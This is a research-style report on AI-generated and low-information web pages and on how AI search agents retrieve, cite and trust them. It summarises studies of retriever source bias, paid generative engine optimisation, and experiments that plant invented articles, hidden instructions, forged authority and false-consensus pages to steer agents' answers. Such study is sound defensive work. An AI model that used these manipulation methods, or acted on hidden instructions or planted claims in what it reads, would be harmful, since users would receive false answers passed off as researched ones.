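*Facing reality?* (2022), a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributes to unnamed "experts" a forecast that "as much as" 90% of online content "may be" synthetic by 2026. It cites a 2020 book about deepfakes by Nina Schick. The forecast covered all media, including images and video. People often credit it to Europol itself and say that 90% would be AI-generated.

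For text, the share is nowhere near what was predicted. About a quarter of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and even among new articles the share was about half. Ahrefs' figure of 74% comes closest, but only because it counts every new page with any AI text at all. These studies can't show whether the prediction held for images and video. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025), who runs Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video, recalls predicting 95% by 2025 and concedes that it is hard to measure how close the internet has come.

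### The pages that AI search tools cite

An agent reads the pages it finds rather than a random sample of the web, so the AI-generated share of those pages matters more than the share overall. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and retrieved the text of 19,154 cited pages. Pangram classified 16% of those pages as AI-generated. If Pangram missed 12–31% of AI-generated pages, as it did in the test on published articles, the true share was roughly 18–23%.

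AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's citations, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because its denominator includes cited pages whose text the researchers could not retrieve. About 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited domains, where Wikipedia and government sites are prominent. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI and found none.

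Graphite got a similar result in an earlier study with a different detector, Surfer. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated, as were 14% of those ranking in Google. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles in Graphite's tests. Correcting for Surfer's error rates lowers the two figures to about 14% and 10%.

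The cited pages therefore seem to include less machine-written text than the English-language web as a whole, though the studies used different detectors and covered different periods. Agents can still expect to come across such text regularly. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and 44% of them had at least one top-ten result that led to a mostly machine-written site. Many agents get about ten results per query. Citation counts also leave out the pages and snippets that an agent reads but doesn't cite.

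### What these studies don't count

None of these studies counts low-information pages. Dolezal and colleagues come closest to measuring quality, because they also tested whether falsehoods became more common as AI text spread. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of refuted claims (r = −0.19, p = 0.27).

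This is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as others. Each person checked claims from five pages, which makes 250 pages at most, or fewer than eight for each month of the study. The test also compared months with each other, and comparing machine-written pages directly with human-written ones would have been more informative. Finally, the model had instructions to skip vague statements, so it would have had little to extract from the video-essay page's remark that its title "can have different answers". A page made up of such remarks could pass without an error.

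Two of the other measurements are closer to information content, but neither captures it. Pages the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages. Generic text would produce that result, but so would many accurate pages on the same few topics. The researchers also measured how much each page's text could be compressed, which indicates how repetitive it is, and found no link with the amount of AI text. But a fluent description of a hotel the generator never saw may compress no better than a guest's report, so this test could miss the difference between them.

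The machine-written share can't replace the missing count because it includes pages like the salon's page about its own opening hours and omits uninformative pages written by people. It may also omit pages that a simple template filled in without a language model. Visokay and colleagues treat any such page from before 2022 as human-written when they calculate false positives.

To count low-information pages properly, researchers would sample pages that agents open, including those written by people or generated from templates, and would need access to each page's subject. For each page, they would write questions that the subject answers but its metadata doesn't, such as whether a hotel has a step-free entrance. A model would answer them once from the metadata alone and once with the page as well, and the researchers would check both sets of answers against the subject. A page that didn't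 improve the answers would count as low-information for a reader with that metadata and that model's general knowledge.

Pages generated only from metadata would be harder to count, because the text alone rarely shows what the generator had to work from. Researchers would need publishers' records of what they gave it, and some publishers would be unlikely to share them. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts between them, on subjects such as eggs. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author.

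## Why do search systems put such pages in front of agents?

Search systems rank pages largely by how well they match a query and by their site's reputation. Neither depends on whether whoever made the page examined the subject. A page generated from a title matches searches for that title almost automatically, and it takes so little work to produce that a publisher can make one for every subject anyone might look up. For many of those subjects, few other pages exist.

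### What a page costs and what it earns

Suppose a language model writes a page about a guesthouse for a tenth of a cent, and ads on the page earn half a cent per visit. One visit then pays for five such pages. If a person charges $20 to go to the guesthouse and describe it, that page needs 4,000 visits to break even, which takes 80 years at 50 visits a year. These prices are invented, but any large gap in cost has the same effect. On subjects that few people search for, ads may pay only for pages written without seeing the subject.

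A publisher with a template and a list of titles can cover every subject, so it doesn't have to guess which ones will attract visitors. That would explain output like the 290,000 posts that He and Govindan traced to a single advertising account. The work doesn't need a strong model either. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) used the small model GPT-5-nano to simulate content farms in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, on the grounds that such businesses prefer cheap, fast models.

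Extra pages on one subject bring diminishing returns, but they can still be worthwhile when pages are this cheap to produce. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Doubao. In one experiment they made up six pieces of equipment and posted between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese media site. The tools cited the single article 24 times and the set of 20 articles 128 times, about five times as often. Each piece of equipment had a different number of articles, so some of the difference in citations may be due to the topics.

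Ads are worth little if the only visitor is an agent, but a publisher can earn money by getting a client into the agent's answer. This is called *generative engine optimisation* (GEO). Liu and colleagues found 13 firms offering it, with advertised entry prices of $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. They also paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an imaging technique that doesn't exist. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, and an hour later the chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. A single purchase can't show how often this works. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a similar trade on Reddit, where companies such as RedRover sell brand placements meant to change AI search results.

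Ordinary businesses also have good reasons to write for machines. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices. One version had more structured data, which is code that labels a page's contents for programs, such as marking a number as a price. It also had extra evidence and product information. Agents fully completed 89.3% of their tasks on that version and 49.3% on the other, though the labels may not account for the whole gain.

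A shop has real stock and prices to label, but the same techniques work on pages that contain no real information. Question-and-answer markup labels one piece of text as a question and the next as its answer, and a template can fill in both from a title. The labels make the text easier for a program to extract but no more informative. *AI Citation Test Finds Source Order Matters Less Than It Looks* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which rewriting sources in a structured form changed how much citation credit each one received.

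### How a page with no answer matches the question

The oldest way to rank pages is to count the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives a page $d$ a score for the query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs on the page, $|d|$ is the page's length and $L$ is the average length. The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly repeating the word stops raising the score, and $b$ sets how much the formula penalizes long pages. IDF, the *inverse document frequency*, gives rare words more weight. A simple version is $\log(N/(1+n_t))$, where $N$ is the number of pages in the index and $n_t$ is the number containing the word.

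Search systems that match words give more weight to rare ones. In an index of a million pages, the word "hotel", found on about 100,000 pages, has a weight of 2.3, while a guesthouse's name found on nine pages has a weight of 11.5. The name therefore counts five times as much, and a page generated from the name will contain it. If the template also adds "Does it have a step-free entrance? Accessibility can vary", the page contains every word of a traveller's query about whether the guesthouse has a step-free entrance. A guest who wrote "we rolled straight in from the street" answered the question without using any of its words.

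Meaning-based matching can find the guest's report. A *neural retriever* turns the query and the page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the page by how well the two lists align. Training gives texts with related meanings similar embeddings, so "rolled straight in" can match "step-free". But a page that only restates the question is also close in meaning, even if it gives no answer.

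The agent's own wording may matter too. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested BM25 and three other word-matching methods on eight collections that mixed human-written documents with versions rewritten by a language model. The methods favoured the human-written documents when people wrote the queries, and the machine-written ones when another language model had rewritten the queries. They have no fixed preference for either source but reward vocabulary that the query and document share. An agent usually writes its own queries, so its searches may favour machine-written pages.

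The publisher also writes the snippet's words, whether the search engine takes them from the page's text or its description. A question-and-answer block provides short passages that are easy to quote, like the one Bing took from the Physics Forums FAQ.

### Do retrieval models prefer machine-written text?

Many search systems rank text written by language models above human-written text with the same meaning, at least in laboratory tests, and the cause seems to be how developers train them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first reported the effect in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They asked language models to rewrite human-written passages without changing the meaning, mixed both versions together and ran searches. Neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten version higher, which the researchers named *source bias*. The bias was stronger in re-rankers, which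 reorder a first list of results.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result with four retrievers and noted that all four had trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant. To separate the effect of the model from that of its training, they tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of queries for which a correct passage ranked first, grouped by who wrote the passage.

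| Retriever and test set | Before: human | Before: machine | After: human | After: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, scientific claims | 27.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| Contriever, Wikipedia questions | 23.5 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, scientific claims | 5.3 | 20.3 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| E5, Wikipedia questions | 33.2 | 19.7 | 11.2 | 13.3 |

After the training, Contriever switched from favouring human text to favouring machine text on both test sets. E5 had no consistent preference before the training and favoured machine text afterwards, though its bias shrank on scientific claims.

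Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in a larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 retriever-dataset combinations, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. Three retrievers with no such training favoured it in 16 of 42 combinations, which rose to 38 after training on MS MARCO. General-purpose models varied widely. BCE favoured human text on 12 of the 14 datasets, while GTE favoured machine text on 13.

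It is less clear what the retrievers learn in training. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. On this account, retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, which machine text usually has. Huang and colleagues found that passages people mark as relevant also have lower perplexity, so a retriever could learn to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between perplexity and retrieval scores was only −0.02 to −0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own trained encoders, it agreed with relevance only about as often as chance. Low perplexity therefore explains at most a small part of the bias.

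None of these studies tested a commercial search engine, so it's unclear whether the engines agents use have the bias. The studies also compared two versions of the same content. A metadata-only page lacks the content of a first-hand page, and a preference for its style might not make up for the missing content.

Yu and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of real search. For each of 1,000 queries, they took ten pages from Google's results and added as many as 20 synthetic pages, which GPT-5-nano wrote by combining the originals. When synthetic pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten places, whether BM25 or a language model ranked the results. The final answers stayed about as accurate as before because the synthetic pages were based on real ones.

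The researchers also generated pages without using the originals and changed the facts in them. When these pages made up the same 67% of the pool, they took 19% of BM25's top ten and only 0.1% of the language model's. This is encouraging because a page generated only from metadata also lacks a first-hand source. But the successful pages also benefited from distinctive keywords in the originals, so access to sources may not explain the whole difference. The altered pages also competed with ten pages that already ranked well on Google, whereas a small guesthouse may not have ten pages about it.

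### The site a page is on

A search system can also rely on a site's reputation. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to their ten tools and collected 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. Reddit was the most-cited site for Google AI and Grok, YouTube for Perplexity, and Wikipedia for ChatGPT.

The researchers then wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article in each pair on a site that the tools cited often and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. The best of the other sites needed 20 articles before any tool cited one, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. Five pairs are too few to estimate how many articles on a rarely cited site generally match one on an often-cited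 site, but the results suggest that a new content farm on its own domain starts at a considerable disadvantage.

A site's reputation is much less useful when anyone can post there. On average, about 13 of a tool's 20 most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. Of 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, 15 had low or moderate barriers both to opening an account and to posting. A site's owner can also add generated text to pages that earned their standing in other ways, as Physics Forums did with its FAQs.

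### Rare queries and an invented concept

A search engine that shows ten results picks the ten best matches it has, even if they are poor. If only nine pages mention a guesthouse, all nine can appear. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, discusses a BBC reporter who exploited the lack of competing pages on a topic. The reporter published one invented page, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then told users that the reporter was very good at eating hot dogs. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a similar test with an invented company. One planted article refuted some of the false claims about the company and added new false claims, which Gemini repeated.

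Liu and colleagues tested this more systematically. They wrote about an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and an opinion on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They published one article on each topic on each of nine platforms, chosen because the AI tools often cited them. The articles contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. The researchers then questioned all ten tools daily for seven days.

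| Topic | Tools that cited an article | English-web tools that did | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 0 of 4 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns count only answers from tools that cited the topic, starting on the day of the first citation. Of all answers in the week, 17.5% cited a planted article.

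*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) focuses on the four English-web tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and adds that the other topics mostly failed. That is true of those four tools in this test. In a follow-up test, however, Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park, and published three posts about each. At least three tools picked up each of nine subjects, and eight tools picked up the most successful one. The tenth, a scented storage box, probably failed because the tools misread its name.

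Competition is the most likely reason for the difference between the three original topics. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so only the planted articles matched it closely, whereas much had already been written on the question about programmers. The keyboard is harder to explain, because it was as fictional as the protocol. But the researchers asked about it as a shopper would, from what suits a particular use to whether to buy, and such questions also match pages about real keyboards. The topics differed in novelty, competition and type of question at once, and the researchers say they can't isolate the cause.

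These articles had specific figures and references to invented institutions, which made them more elaborate than most metadata-only pages, so the experiment doesn't establish that a page of boilerplate would do as well. But it shows that a page can get into AI answers even when its subject doesn't exist and no first-hand page could have corrected it. A tool can also cite a page without adopting its claims. Once Perplexity had found the concept, it cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated an invented detail.

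### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

In March 2024 Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against *scaled content abuse*. As it stood in early 2025, the policy forbids generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users, "no matter how it's created". Google gives several examples:

- using generative AI to produce many pages that add no value for users
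- scraping feeds or search results to fill pages that offer little value
- stitching together content from different sites without adding anything
- spreading the pages over several sites to hide how many there are
- making pages that contain search keywords but make little sense to a reader.

Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* shortens the first example to "Using generative AI to create content", which omits the important condition. The policy is about purpose and value, so a salon may have a language model write up its opening hours. *The Problem With Video Essays* looks like a case of stitching, but the policy also depends on the publisher's purpose, which isn't clear from the page. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its results changed similarly: the 2025 edition replaced its section on auto-generated content with four more specific kinds of spam, according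 to Affiverse's *Google overhauls spam definitions in major search quality update*.

Google enforces the policy with automated systems and with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a *manual action*. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Practical Ecommerce reported widespread manual actions in March 2024 against sites with large amounts of AI-generated and low-grade content. In April, Google reported in *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that its results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content. It had expected a 40% reduction. Google didn't explain in the announcement how it measured this, and AI-written text has become much more common since.

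An agent may get less protection from these penalties than a person using Google does. The penalties don't directly affect an agent whose search tool uses another company's index. Even on Google, sites under a manual action can still appear in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the ordinary results, according to a January 2025 report by Search Engine Roundtable.

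## How well do agents judge a single unreliable source?

AI search tools mostly cite reputable sites in everyday use, but in experiments, a single detailed false page among many true ones changed most of the answers that agents had been getting right. Models from 2026 were also vulnerable. A vague page probably does less damage because it gives the agent no wrong answer to repeat.

### What AI search tools cite

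In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded the pages that AI tools cite rather than their answers. They put 100 questions to eight search-enabled language models, three AI search tools and Google, and collected 3,996 pages. A language model then scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The page answers the question fully, so the reader needn't look further |
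| Factual accuracy | Readers can verify the claims, ideally through primary sources |
| Objectivity | The tone is neutral and the page pushes no single agenda |
| Freshness | Someone updated the page recently, or it suits the period in question |
| Author accountability | A named author has credentials that a reader can check |
| Ownership accountability | The site is open about who owns and funds it |
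| Domain authority | The site has a long-standing reputation |
| Layout clarity | Ads don't get in the way of the text |

The overall score, out of 100, gives the first three criteria one and a half times the weight of the others. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 and Grok-4.1-Fast second with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, including Google's top five results at 79.9, so most of the AI tools chose pages about as good as those an ordinary search returns. One of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third, but barely ahead of the next few systems.

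These criteria wouldn't reliably catch a metadata-only page, because none of them measures whether the author examined the subject. The rubric gives plausible "common knowledge" without evidence 3 out of 5 for accuracy. Much of *The Problem With Video Essays* fits that description, and the page's bland FAQ could score well on objectivity. Relevance is the criterion most likely to expose such a page, since a page that matches keywords but misses the question gets a 2. GPT-5's sources scored 3.92 for relevance, slightly below Google's 3.95, so GPT-5's lead came from the other criteria.

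For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested four assistants on subjects that attract misinformation (health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues). In the second half of 2025 they took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They asked each assistant about each claim in six wordings, half written as if by a user checking the claim and half as if by a user who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 domains.

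| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Conversations citing disinformation | Statements that a cited page supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so even a 2% rate of citing disinformation affected roughly one conversation in seven. A rare bad source can also dominate an answer. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible site, about 60% of the factual statements in its answer relied on such sites. The wording of the question mattered less. The share of GPT-4o's citations that were non-credible rose from 1.8% for the sceptical user to 2.7% for the believer, a difference that could be chance.

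GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its citations were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. This is weak evidence that reasoning improves the choice of sources, because GPT-5 switched modes on its own and may have done so on questions with better sources. The percentages also exclude unrated sites, which would probably include a new content farm.

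In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited the AI-written summaries above Google's results. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page. But Google's first link scored higher, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.74 for the overviews on the same searches, and the top five links scored about the same as the overviews. Only 60% of the overviews' citations led to a site with a credibility score.

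Xu and colleagues also broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each one against the cited pages. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted on 1.4%. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers couldn't check social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the remaining errors came from weather pages that had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

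An assistant can choose suitable sources and still misreport them. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, May 2026) examined ten search models' answers to 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Of the 761,495 citations, 27.1% led to a type of source unsuited to the topic, such as a personal blog for a medical question, and 30.6% misreported the source. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source in only 8.0% of its citations but misreported the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misreported them less often (12.3%).

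The 30.6% rate is much higher than the rate for Google's overviews, probably in part because Seo and colleagues compared each sentence only with the page it cited, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited.

These audits mostly rate a site's reputation or type, which doesn't reliably show whether the author saw the subject. A guest's blog may be the only first-hand page about a guesthouse, while a respected travel site may carry text generated from the guesthouse's name. The audits also can't show whether an agent can tell a false page from a true one, because they don't record which pages it rejected or why. Testing that requires controlling what the agent finds.

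### One false article in an invented web

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used GPT-5 to generate four small webs about laws, organisations and events that don't exist. Together they contained 15,476 articles on 77 sites, 43% of which were unreliable by design. The researchers wrote questions with known answers and dropped any that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts. That left 587 questions that GPT-5 could rarely answer from memory.

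Each agent had up to 100 rounds to use two tools. One returned ten search results, each with a title, snippet and domain, and the other opened an article. In half of the runs, the researchers put an extra article making detailed false claims about the question's topic at the top of the first list of results. Six models each answered every question ten times with the extra article and ten times without it. A seventh model, Claude Opus 4.1, marked the answers.

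One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. A planted article gives $8.7 million, cites an invented study and attributes the lower figure to an earlier draft of the law. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, opened the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and gave the same wrong answer.

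| Model | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5's score fell by 72% and GPT-4o's by 86%. The two small models almost never answered correctly in either condition, so their scores don't measure how they judge sources.

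GPT-5 made barely more tool calls with the planted article (6.61 on average) than without it (6.45), although an agent that noticed a conflict between its sources would normally look for more evidence. The models also stayed confident when they were wrong, even though the prompt included the instruction "Be skeptical", a warning that some articles might contain fabrications, and advice to compare several sources.

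People using the same search tool scored 98% without the planted article and 93% with it. They answered only 50 questions, all from one of the four invented webs. Each participant also saw the same question in both conditions, so someone who had already found the right answer might have remembered it. The reported sample also can't be complete, because no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 93%. Still, the result shows that the articles contained enough evidence to answer the questions, which is the only claim Shah and Ozgur use it to support.

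The questions, tools and true articles were the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the planted article. A lack of evidence doesn't explain the result either, because Shah and Ozgur's agents could have found the truth by searching again. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which a model rewrites search results to support a wrong answer and the researchers exclude any that still contain the right one. An agent in that test can resist the wrong answer only by relying on what it already knows.

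The experiment doesn't show which feature of the article made accuracy collapse. The article came first in the results, but it also addressed the question's topic directly and, in the penalty example, gave a reason in advance to dismiss the true figure. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents give too much weight to the top result, but they never tried the article in a lower position. GPT-5 got 65.1% of its answers right on a web where many sites were already unreliable, so the mere presence of false articles doesn't explain the collapse.

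A later experiment suggests that a false page's position in the search results matters little. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents false documents written for their tasks. The agents' final reports adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when these documents came near the top of the results and 64.5% when they came near the bottom. These agents wrote long reports rather than short answers, so position might matter more for an agent that stops after reading one or two pages.

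### Newer models

All six models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment came from OpenAI, which has since replaced them. Newer models also often failed similar tests in the summer of 2026. *DRNOISE* (July 2026) has 100 tasks in which the agent must work out the answer from ordinary business records. In one task, the agent has to find the supplier that had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record names the supplier, but two separate sets of records lead to it. The researchers then add one false page, such as a trade-magazine review that names a different supplier.

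| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Switched from the right answer to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only the tasks that the model solved without the false page. In most of the tasks it failed once the page was added, the agent therefore adopted the page's false answer rather than merely getting confused.

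GPT-5.4 searched less when the false page was present, averaging 4.5 searches rather than 7.1. It found at least one true record in every run, but a complete set in only 16 of 100 runs, down from 45. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, GPT-5's number of tool calls hardly changed, so searching less can't fully explain such failures. But in both tests, the agents often settled for the false answer when they could have kept checking.

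The tasks differ, so these scores don't show that GPT-5.4 is a worse judge than GPT-5. In *DRNOISE*, the false page states an answer outright, while the true answer has to be pieced together. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a true page that stated the answer directly, GPT-5.4's score with the false page present rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. (The 12 comes from a single run, while the 15.7% in the table is an average of three.) That version is closer to the hotel case, where a guest may simply write that there are no steps. Even so, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false page.

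Given all the records at once, GPT-5.4 could usually reason through the conflict. It solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. A general instruction to verify what it retrieved raised its score only from 12 to 28. Instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, although whoever wrote them already knew what kind of page to warn against.

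Zhu and colleagues, also writing in July 2026, found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they do. They tested agents using DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when there was no false document. Adding one led an average of 54.7% of reports to adopt it, and adding more produced no consistent increase. The researchers had kept only documents that five models, including the three inside the agents, identified as misleading when asked to check them. Yet the same models often accepted those documents when writing reports.

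A page can mislead an agent even if every sentence on it is true. In *Lazy Grounding* (August 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave agents pages that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one asked. For example, an agent asked who officially won the Oscar for Best Picture might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The largest fall was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same questions.

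The mixed-up descriptions on *The Problem With Video Essays* could mislead an agent in the same way. Format may also matter, since Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer 23% of the time when the page put it in a labelled answer field and 19% of the time when it was in ordinary prose. With 100 questions, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives some reason to worry about pages built as FAQs.

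Opening fewer of these pages may have protected Gemini. The snippets appeared in all 100 runs the researchers examined for each model, but Tongyi opened at least one of the added pages in 74 runs and Gemini in only two. On another benchmark, however, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% when the pages were present, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

### Would a vague page do the same?

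The false pages that Shah and Ozgur wrote, and those written for *DRNOISE*, contradict the truth in detail, whereas a metadata-only page often makes no definite claims. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (June 2026) provide the closest evidence on such noncommittal text in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave three open-weight models questions on common sense, general knowledge and morality, sometimes with a passage of extra text. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while filler of similar length with no content changed it by at most 6.

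So the large falls in accuracy probably don't carry over to a page that says only that accessibility "can vary", because the page gives no answer for an agent to adopt. *DRNOISE* supports this. GPT-5.4 switched to the false claim on 54% of the tasks it had previously solved when the claim came from an anonymous forum post in hedged language, compared with 84% when it came from the trade-magazine review. The hedging may account for only part of the difference, because the post and the review also differed in their apparent source.

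Becker and colleagues' result is limited, however, because their models could often answer from general knowledge and had only to ignore the filler. No model knows from training whether a guesthouse that opened last month has a step-free entrance. If an agent finds only vague pages about the guesthouse, it may guess and cite one of them as support. Filler could cause this error even if it hardly distracts a model from something it knows.

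The agents' failure to check a claim before relying on it is more likely to carry over to metadata-only pages, because many of them give definite answers. A generated statement such as "Yes, the entrance is step-free" gives an agent a direct answer, as the false page in *DRNOISE* does, and so does the "Not reported" on OpenTrain AI's page. An agent that accepts direct answers without checking their source would accept these too.

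The resulting errors would be harder to notice because a page generated from metadata is often right by luck (56% of the time in the hotel example), while a planted false page is always wrong. The same bad habit would therefore lower accuracy less with metadata-only pages, and a test that counted only correct answers could make the agent look more careful than it is.

In all of these experiments, the agent also had a way to find the truth. For a small guesthouse there may be no first-hand page, and the agent should then tell the user that it couldn't find out. Shah and Ozgur give no credit for that response, which is fair because their articles contained the answers. They criticise o1 for replying that its data were incomplete after ten tool calls, when several articles had what it needed. A test of judgment about vague pages would also need questions that the search results can't answer.

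## Do agents mistake several similar pages for independent confirmation?

Many agents do. One model endorsed an invented brand about twice as often when it found three pages of different kinds recommending it as when it found only one. Other models hardly responded to the same pages. Some newer models can weigh overlapping reports almost perfectly when a prompt states how the reports overlap, but web pages seldom provide that information. The experiments also used planted pages or artificial reports, so their results apply only partly to pages that agree because separate generators worked from the same title.

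People also make the mistake of treating overlapping signals as independent, which economists call *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several studies in which people did this.

### Planted pages among real ones

The most detailed evidence comes from SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues' test of 44 requests for recommendations. Each of 13 models answered every request seven times, once with ordinary Google results and once under each of six manipulations. For each request, the researchers invented a brand to promote. Their planted pages replaced one to three of the ten results and always appeared in the agent's first search. GPT-5.4-mini wrote these pages, and human reviewers removed signs that would have revealed they were planted.

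| Manipulation | What the researchers changed | Average success over 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Text that visitors can't see tells the agent what to recommend | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim | Text that visitors can't see presents evidence for the brand | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | The snippet promotes the brand, but the page is neutral | 1.2% | 4.5% |
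| Forged authority | One page poses as an institutional or expert source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False consensus | Three pages of different types agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | A review cites an authority page, and a forum post cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

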